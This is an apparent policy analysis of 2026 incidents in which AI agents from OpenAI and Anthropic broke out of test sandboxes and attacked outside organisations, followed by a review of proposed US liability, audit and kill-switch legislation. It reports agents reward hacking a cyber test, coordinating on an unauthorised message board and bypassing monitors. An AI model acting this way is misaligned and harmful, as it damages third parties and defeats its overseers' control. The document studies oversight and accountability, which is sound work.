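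Accounts differ on what the agents were doing at the time. Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation traced the incident to a training run between May and July. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced models, said the agents were taking a test of cyber skills, and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. That makes it a form of reward hacking, like the boat that set itself on fire to earn points, but this time the damage was to another company.

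On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a review by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes several cases linked to OpenAI, including an attack on the software registry RubyGems, access to an Australian government website that held health information, and more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. A scan looks for security weaknesses and does not by itself mean that anyone got in.

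| Incident | Date in 2026 | Scale | Who found it | Time until the public knew | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents | 3 days for the attack; at most 10 for OpenAI's role | The public, first by Hugging Face and then by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | One malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic reported it | Up to four months | The public, on 30 July |
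| RubyGems (linked to OpenAI) | May | Hundreds of packages; the registry paused new signups | Independent researchers made the link to OpenAI | The link emerged later | OpenAI says it is investigating |
| Australian government website (OpenAI) | Unclear | One site holding health information | Unclear | Public by 30 September | OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" across all its incidents |

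The public learned of the Hugging Face attack quickly because the victim noticed and disclosed it. Anthropic's earliest case took months to become public. If a victim notices nothing, or cannot tell whose agent was responsible, everyone else depends on the developer to find the incident in its own records and report it.

On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports on the Hugging Face attack. METR examined the agents' behaviour, their recorded reasoning and how they worked together, and found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. This is far more detail than journalists could have obtained. But METR described its investigation as brief, and as a nonprofit it had no legal power to demand records or question staff. Nobody has published a comparable outside study of the RubyGems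 attack, where the evidence for OpenAI's involvement includes package names containing "oai" and code that looked machine-written.

The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it. OpenAI says an internal research model was the main cause of the Hugging Face attack.

The 2026 incidents do not show how common such accidents are. About 58% of the agents on the message board took part in the Hugging Face attack, but that figure covers only one incident, not all comparable runs. A lawsuit by Florida's attorney general alleges that developers were examining tens of thousands of cases of agents bypassing limits or monitors, but this figure also lacks a total number of runs for comparison. None of the incidents caused mass casualties, so they are also weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

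### Why hacking laws fit poorly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that criminal law normally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. A person who knowingly broke into Hugging Face would meet both requirements. Soon after the attack, Alston & Bird (2026) advised clients that it is harder to decide whether the requirements are met when software breaks in, because an agent may go beyond its limits while pursuing an ordinary goal.

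The law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a company cannot shift the blame onto its agent. But prosecutors still need a person who meant to break in, and there may have been no such person at OpenAI, as Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in September, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Another witness described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network. That case is legally simpler because the attacker intended the crime.

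Some scholars think the problem of intent is overstated. Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* sets out the five factors they would have courts consider:

- how far the system went beyond what a person had directed;
- how persistently it pursued its goal;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
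- how well anyone can explain its behaviour;
- the setting in which it was used.

The first two factors would count heavily against OpenAI, since the agents left their sandbox and kept going. But no court has adopted this test. Courts usually base a corporation's intent on that of an employee, and in the Hugging Face attack there may be no employee who had the intent. The argument is therefore more promising for civil claims than for criminal charges.

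The hacking law also lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue for damages. Hugging Face could probably show such a loss, but it would again have to prove intent. It could not easily argue careless engineering instead, because the statute bars civil claims for the negligent design of software.

Negligence law outside the statute fits better. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a legally recognised injury. The cause would be fairly easy to prove because OpenAI has acknowledged what its agents did. The parties would argue mainly about whether OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, watched them closely enough and reacted in time. Courts in many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, so staff time spent cleaning up servers might not count, whereas an injury at a hospital would.

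Courts have begun to treat some AI systems as products, which gives people another way to sue over harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot that she blamed for her son's suicide. The court found that the app could count as a product and that her claims concerned its design, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. This early ruling did not decide who was at fault. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case.

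Two lawsuits already test parts of this law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the claim, and points to its published technical report and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that an outside party has approved. If the attorney general wins, a state court order could impose a requirement on OpenAI close to one that Congress has declined to impose on any developer.

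### The FTC and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone meant to hack. Deception would be the simpler theory if a company had told customers its tests were safely isolated when it knew they were not. To prove unfairness, the agency must show that the practice caused consumers substantial harm, that they could not reasonably have avoided it, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. The agency has used this power against companies with lax data security, and could plausibly extend it to companies that contain AI agents poorly. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told the October panel that the agency would look at the company's conduct rather than treat the model as the responsible party.

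The FTC has broad authority but limited remedies. In a first case of this kind, it can usually obtain an order governing future conduct but not a fine, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to win money for victims. Hugging Face therefore could not rely on the FTC to recover its costs.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An investigation does not mean that the FTC has found a violation or will sue.

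Congress has heard testimony mostly from people outside the companies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. He said Altman had declined to appear before the Senate, according to RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion article critical of Hawley's plans. On 30 September the subcommittee Hawley chairs held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* lists researchers and legal experts among the witnesses.

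Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that agents now do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Senators can subpoena a company's records, which would help establish what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

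### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, the first of the three liability proposals, in September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face attack. They were mainly concerned about chatbots that harm children. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a right to sue in federal court. It was still awaiting action in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

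The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue a developer. They could also sue a "deployer", a person or company that uses the system, if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The claimant would have to prove, as more likely than not, one of four things:

1. The developer took too little care over the design, and this caused the harm.
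2. It took too little care over instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm.
3. The system did not match an express promise, and this caused the harm.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed, and the defect caused the harm.

The fourth route is strict liability, which means the developer pays even if it took every possible precaution. For a defective design, the claimant would normally also have to show that a safer reasonable alternative existed at the time of sale or distribution. The bill drops that requirement for a "manifestly unreasonable" design.

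Parts of the bill suit the Hugging Face case well. Its definition of design includes training, testing, and unexpected skills and behaviours, so OpenAI could not easily argue that the agents' conduct had nothing to do with how it built them. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law. Claimants would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For most people, that period would run into the summer of 2030. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* warns that applying new liability to past conduct raises due process questions.

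But Hugging Face might not be able to sue under the bill, because it is a company and the section on who may sue lists individuals and public officials. Elsewhere the bill defines a claimant as any "person", including a corporation, and one heading refers to "harm to business", so a court could read it either way. A user whose account the agents had damaged would have a clearer right to sue, as would the attorney general of that user's state.

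Timing is the more serious obstacle. OpenAI says an internal model was mainly responsible, and the company had not sold or distributed that model. A strict liability claim would probably fail for that reason, and the test of a safer alternative would be hard to apply because it also depends on the time of sale or distribution. The claim about warnings depends on what the developer knew when the product left its control, and Hugging Face was not a user whom OpenAI could have warned. An amendment could fix most of these problems by applying the tests from the moment a developer first runs a system, even internally.

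### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to address hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

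The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. Victims would probably use the civil claim already in the hacking law. Any company with $5,000 in losses can bring that claim, so Hugging Face would not face the doubt about standing that the AI LEAD Act creates.

OpenAI was both developer and operator. If the agents were taking a test of cyber skills, as METR described, OpenAI could hardly claim it had no reason to know they might be able to hack. The case would depend on whether the sandbox and the monitoring were reasonable safeguards. The sandbox's failure alone does not prove it was unreasonable, and a jury would need to hear what other developers were doing at the time. Government or industry standards for containing agents would make the jury's decision easier.

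The operator test is harder to interpret because, as summarised, it depends on whether the agent was reckless. Recklessness is a state of mind, and software has none in the legal sense. In Hawley's own account, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, the test is whether the user who deploys the agent was reckless. The law would work better if it used that version.

Prosecutors could not use the bill to bring criminal charges over the July attack, because the Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after they acted. The bill also covers only hacking. It would not help the victims of the hospital agent that cancels urgent operations, because that agent would not break into any system.

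Murphy said the bill would make the heads of large AI companies develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". A prosecutor would ordinarily have to prove what an executive knew or did, so convicting one would be much harder than winning a verdict against the company.

### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. The wording may change, since members release discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the draft as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

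Hugging Face is such a third party because its claim arises from an attack by OpenAI's agents, not from a purchase. If Congress kept a negligence test in the final text, Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. Under strict liability, it would need to prove only its loss and the agents' part in causing it. Trahan's proposal concerns harm from agents generally, so it could also apply to accidents that involve no hacking.

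### Would liability prevent accidents?

The case for liability is that it gives a company a financial reason to be careful without requiring officials to know which precautions are best. DT Next's *Product liability*, a newspaper editorial, notes that lawsuits forced makers of cars, aircraft and tobacco to change how they did business. It compares strict liability to owning a tiger, since the owner must pay if the tiger bites a neighbour, however well the owner trained or guarded it. Liability also applies to conduct inside a laboratory.

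Opponents say heavy penalties would slow American developers in their competition with China. RedState compares the Hawley–Murphy bill to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use its car to escape. This is a fair objection to liability for misuse, and according to The Fulcrum, the White House's March framework also opposes holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. The comparison does not fit the Hugging Face attack, in which the developer was running the AI itself and no third party was misusing it.

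**Proving cause** will be harder in other cases. Suppose a hospital's agent from one company passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third, and together they delete patient records. Each developer could say that its own agent behaved reasonably. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) points out that no human may have chosen that combination of agents, and calls for lawmakers to require records that trace each step. This difficulty didn't arise in the Hugging Face attack because every agent belonged to one company, which had the agents' messages. The owners of RubyGems, by contrast, would have to prove whose agents attacked them before they could argue about fault.

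**Very large losses** weaken liability in a different way, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is planning a test with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer can lose no more than $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $100 million. If it considered only money, it would refuse to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though this would prevent $2 billion in expected damage. If the damage occurred, most of the victims' losses would also go uncompensated.

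The AI LEAD Act partly deals with insolvency by letting claimants sue the deployer if the developer cannot pay. That does not help when the two are the same company, as at OpenAI, or when the deployer is a small business. The October panel discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which nuclear reactor operators carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident. An insurer with its own money at risk might inspect a developer's sandbox before offering coverage. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and nobody has measured how often these accidents happen. Price-Anderson also caps what the industry must pay, so a large enough disaster would still leave victims dependent on Congress.

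Contracts can also weaken liability. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The AI LEAD Act would void terms that unreasonably limit liability. Hugging Face never agreed to such terms, so they cannot bind it.

Stronger liability may harm disclosure most. OpenAI's technical report helped outsiders understand the July attack, but it also gave possible claimants an admission that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A company that expected a large judgment might publish less or investigate less thoroughly. Anthropic's incidents came to light when Anthropic reported them, and stronger liability without a duty to report would give the next developer a reason to keep quiet.

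This is a good reason to pair liability with mandatory reporting of serious incidents, as regulators already do for car crashes. A developer that must report can't stay silent without breaking the law. Congress could also let courts reduce penalties for developers that promptly disclose incidents, without reducing victims' compensation.

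## Bills to audit developers and stop dangerous models

Several bills in Congress would let officials act before an accident, by having someone check a developer's safety measures or by ordering the developer to switch a model off. Victims' lawsuits and mandatory incident reports come too late to prevent a first accident. None of the bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an early bill of this kind in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's repealed executive order. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that released a model without complying would be fined at least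 $1 million a day. Testers would look for signs that a model might escape human control, help an enemy or damage critical infrastructure.

The bill requires developers to cooperate but does not require their models to pass the evaluation. Its sponsors wanted to gather evidence first, so the department would have about a year to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The later bills do not include this evidence-gathering stage.

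### What the FRONTIER Act asks of each developer

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. They took the safety rules from their broader June draft and left its research and workforce provisions to other bills. The act would provide for audits and reports, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". The act would also create a power to suspend a model, which the essay calls "a big stick".

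The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts companies into three tiers, counting the money of their affiliates over the previous three years:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- A *large* frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
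- A *very large* frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

The duties grow with each tier. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results by the day it releases the model.

Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. Each company would state in its plan which abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Because a company might promise very little, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

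Each year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had substantially complied with its plan. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the audit would test only compliance, a company could pass by following a poor plan.

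The bill focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The last two cases include accidents.

All frontier developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If someone might soon die or suffer serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement. Members of the public could file reports too. Large developers would also send the government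 a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The June order on testing contains no similar provisions.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and keep a public register of large developers. Breaking the reporting and audit rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could sue.

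### Licensed verifiers

Each very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safety measures are good enough. The assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. Its report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any criticism, and the assessor another seven to judge whether the response was adequate.

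Under the bill's standard, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $20 billion, so the model would pass on a simple calculation. Many people would object to a company taking that chance on everyone's behalf. The department could tell assessors in its rules to give extra weight to very large losses, but the bill does not require that.

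An assessor would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. Victims could sue the assessor only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Losing the licence would therefore be the main penalty for careless work.

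### Emergency orders

The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk but does not specify how soon the disaster must be expected. The secretary would have to consult the new under secretary but would not need their agreement.

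An order would at first be provisional and last up to 45 days. The secretary would normally notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, but could skip this step if the danger was too close. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new findings.

A company that received a provisional order on 1 March could ask for a hearing until 11 March. If it asked on the last day, the secretary would have until 10 April to decide. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April at the latest. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but no court could review the provisional order before a final order was issued, except on certain constitutional grounds. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, the company could lose six weeks of business without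 a judge examining the evidence. The bill limits repeated use of this tactic by requiring materially different facts for another provisional order.

Orders would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output, so a developer could not avoid an order by relaunching the model under another name. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to 10 years. But an order could not recall copies of an open-weight model that others had already downloaded.

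The bill would bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, had argued for legislation after an earlier federal intervention that it said gave the affected company "no due process". The clause would make it harder for officials to improvise restrictions, although they might avoid it by giving a different reason, such as export security.

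### The November revision

Trahan's 19 November outline would widen the bill's duty to report incidents. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, it would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most of the work of creating its successors.

These additions address the risk that, if one model writes the training code for the next and chooses its data, a mistake could pass between them while fewer engineers read the work. The July text partly addresses this through its reports on internal use. A duty aimed at self-improvement would give auditors something more specific to examine, but Congress would have to decide when ordinary help with coding becomes self-improvement. Congress could require developers to record any decisions in building a new model that no person reviewed.

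Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act that would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity, including evidence that a model could speed up AI development by itself. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

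### The Kill Switch Act and its rivals

Moran also joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) linked the Kill Switch Act to OpenAI's admission days earlier that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down a system, stop it from producing output and cut off users. It would apply only to systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year.

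The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a company to take "proportionate" action after one of these incidents:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
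- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is very broad. A coding agent that rewrote a test so that its faulty program seemed to pass would arguably qualify. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something so small, but the company would still have to report it within 15 days. The department could therefore receive huge numbers of trivial reports.

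A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and would get an answer, or an automatic refusal, within five days. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go directly to a federal appeals court, a faster route to a judge than the FRONTIER Act provides.

Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would invalidate a Homeland Security order based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the other law expressly referred to its emergency powers, which the Kill Switch Act does not do. Homeland Security could still respond to an incident that had already happened, but companies would have an argument for challenging its orders in court.

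In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. Stan, summarising a Reuters report, wrote in September that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

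Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government review, which is voluntary for developers under the June order, to be mandatory. The developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill, mentioned earlier, overlaps with the FRONTIER Act's rules on disclosure, outside checks and incident reports.

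In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). It would pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER threshold. It would also ban superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

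| Proposal | Who is covered | Main requirements | Office in charge | When it could stop a model | Penalties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Take part in government testing | Energy Department | If the developer has not cooperated before release | At least $1 million a day | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for richer ones | Public reports, incident reports, safety plans, audits, private verifiers | Commerce Department | Imminent catastrophic risk | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an order | House Energy and Commerce Committee; revised text unpublished |
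| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies offering systems with over $100 million in training costs and $500 million in annual revenue | Ability to shut down; incident reports within 15 days | Homeland Security, through CISA | After a listed incident | $2 million a day; $20 million for violating the emergency provisions | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty of care; testing under negotiation | Undecided | Before release, if judged unsafe | Unknown | No text published by mid-September |
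| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Generally, systems of at least 10^25 operations | Pause, then safety rules; no superintelligence | New AI department | Automatically, until rules are ready | Fines, up to 20 years in prison, 10-year industry ban | In committee in both chambers |

### Three bills and the Hugging Face attack

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) used the attack on Hugging Face to argue for his Kill Switch Act, but the bill might not cover that attack. Suppose the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had all been in force when OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026.

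**Under the FRONTIER Act**, OpenAI would almost certainly count as a very large developer, and the models involved probably exceeded 10^26 operations. The best ground for reporting the attack would be loss of control, a term the bill does not define. The bill does not exclude tests either. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it could switch the agents off. That defence would be weak, since the attack ended on 13 July and the company did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

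The 72-hour period would have begun when OpenAI had enough evidence to suspect its agents. If that was 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly about two days before then, so the deadline would have changed little. It also could not have made OpenAI report the attack before noticing it. The bill might have helped more afterwards, because the under secretary could have ordered a special assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, with access to records that METR could not demand.

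A stop order would have been much harder to justify. The secretary would have needed evidence that the agents posed a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The agents had broken into a company that hosts software, and the attack was over before OpenAI identified them, though the same agents could conceivably have attacked hospitals.

Whether the **Kill Switch Act** would cover the case depends first on which model counts. OpenAI mainly blamed an internal model that it had not offered to anyone or earned money from, so that model would fail both commercial tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, according to Nextgov, and OpenAI had released it widely on 9 July. But it could not have earned any revenue in 2025, the year the bill's revenue test would use. Read literally, that test exempts every new model until at least the January after its release,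 the period when officials know least about it. The department could avoid this result by treating a family of models as one technology or by updating the definition.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This might cover the OpenAI incident, because the company described an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced exploitation, according to Broadband Breakfast. Government lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". That argument is sensible, but the bill sets no such limit on "other structured testing". The exclusion would also matter less if the incident arose in a training run, as one researcher told the October panel.

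If the government won both arguments, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report. Homeland Security could then have ordered it to stop running the models, without showing that a catastrophe was near. Lieu could make this outcome more certain by having the bill cover internal models and exclude only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** would have prevented the attack if its pause on training had begun before OpenAI finished training the internal model. If the pause had begun later, the outcome would have depended on whether an internal test counts as deployment.

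### Private verifiers or government examiners

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, argues that competing private assessors can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a statute. Private assessors could also pay specialists more than NIST can, and the government would not have to build every testing laboratory itself. Fathom takes no money from frontier developers, but it has long promoted licensed verifiers and so has a stake in the idea.

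Each developer would choose and pay its own examiner, which creates a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities whose sellers were paying them. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection, because assessors must show that they are independent of the AI industry and their reports go straight to the government. But only a handful of companies would qualify as very large developers. An assessor with two clients could lose half its income by offending one of them, so the threat of losing its licence would have to outweigh the threat of losing a client.

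Government examiners can also face pressure, as CAISI does when it both promotes and tests American AI. An assessor licensed by the Commerce Department would also face some political pressure.

Capacity is a problem for both private audits and government assessments. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, also from ARI, notes that an independent private market for this work does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry. It was commenting on a separate plan for compulsory CAISI evaluations, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. That requirement would be nearly meaningless if CAISI lacked the staff to finish evaluations on time.

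The FRONTIER Act's private checks would take time to begin. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the department then licensed the first assessor on 1 December, developers would have another year to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until June 2029. CAISI has evaluated models for years and could start much sooner if Congress funded the work.

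The best course would be to give CAISI compulsory access now and add private assessors as they show they can do the work well. CAISI could keep the tests that need classified information, while assessors did the slower work of examining company records and management. The government should also choose which assessor examines which developer, with assessors paid from a common fee. That would keep the expertise of a private market without letting companies pick a lenient assessor.

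### When should the government be able to step in?

Supporters of a narrow stop order have a good case. Hospitals and banks may depend on a model, so switching it off could itself cause an accident. An official could also use the power against a company for political reasons. ARI complains that the administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A strict legal test with written findings would improve on that.

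The FRONTIER Act does not clearly require developers to promptly fix problems that an assessor finds but that fall short of an emergency. For example, an assessor might find in January that a developer's agents can escape from its test environment. If the developer promised a repair by October and the assessor replied that this was too slow, the developer would have met its duty to respond even if it kept the October date. The government and the public would know about the problem. The bill does tell the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

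If the developer had broken its own safety plan, the attorney general could ask a court to make it comply, but that does not help when the plan is too weak. Even Fathom, which strongly supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The Kill Switch Act is useful here because its rules could provide for a range of steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or restoring an earlier version. Congress could combine the two approaches, allowing limited corrections when an assessor finds a serious fault and reserving a complete shutdown for imminent disaster. In the January example, officials could require the developer to disconnect the agents from the internet until it repaired the test environment. Customers would notice nothing, and the company could keep its business while it appealed.

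A power to block releases, as in the Senate draft, would help with dangers that begin when customers get a model, but not with harm a model causes inside the developer's own laboratory, unless the final bill also covers internal use.

### What size tests miss

Size thresholds spare small companies the cost of audits. An annual audit that is a minor expense for a giant company could consume much of a small one's safety budget. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the act's approach, saying it focuses on a handful of companies and leaves startups free to innovate.

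The financial tests still produce strange results, because a developer must meet both to reach a higher tier. A company that had spent $12 billion on AI in three years but earned only $45 million would fall into the lowest tier. It would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but would need no safety plan, audit or verifier. It might be secretly building one of the most capable models in the world. Spending alone would be a better test, since revenue measures how well a company sells its products, which has little to do with the risk of its research.

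Compute thresholds need to fall as training methods improve, or they will miss more capable models, but the FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary only raise them. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million limit has a similar weakness. If an hour on an AI chip costs $2 and provides about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, $100 million buys roughly 7 × 10^25 operations, close to the FRONTIER threshold. If the price of computing halves, a developer can train a model with twice as many operations before the bill applies. Homeland Security could correct this in its annual update of the definitions.

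Moran's reporting bill instead asks the Commerce Department to designate models by their capabilities. This could cover a small model with dangerous capabilities, but only after someone had tested it. Congress could automatically require basic information from developers whose models exceed a computing power threshold, and let officials add a smaller model when tests show a serious danger.

### A pause or development under rules

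Supporters of a pause believe that rules written while development continues will always arrive too late. This view gained some support in 2026, when unreleased models broke into other organisations' systems. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda.

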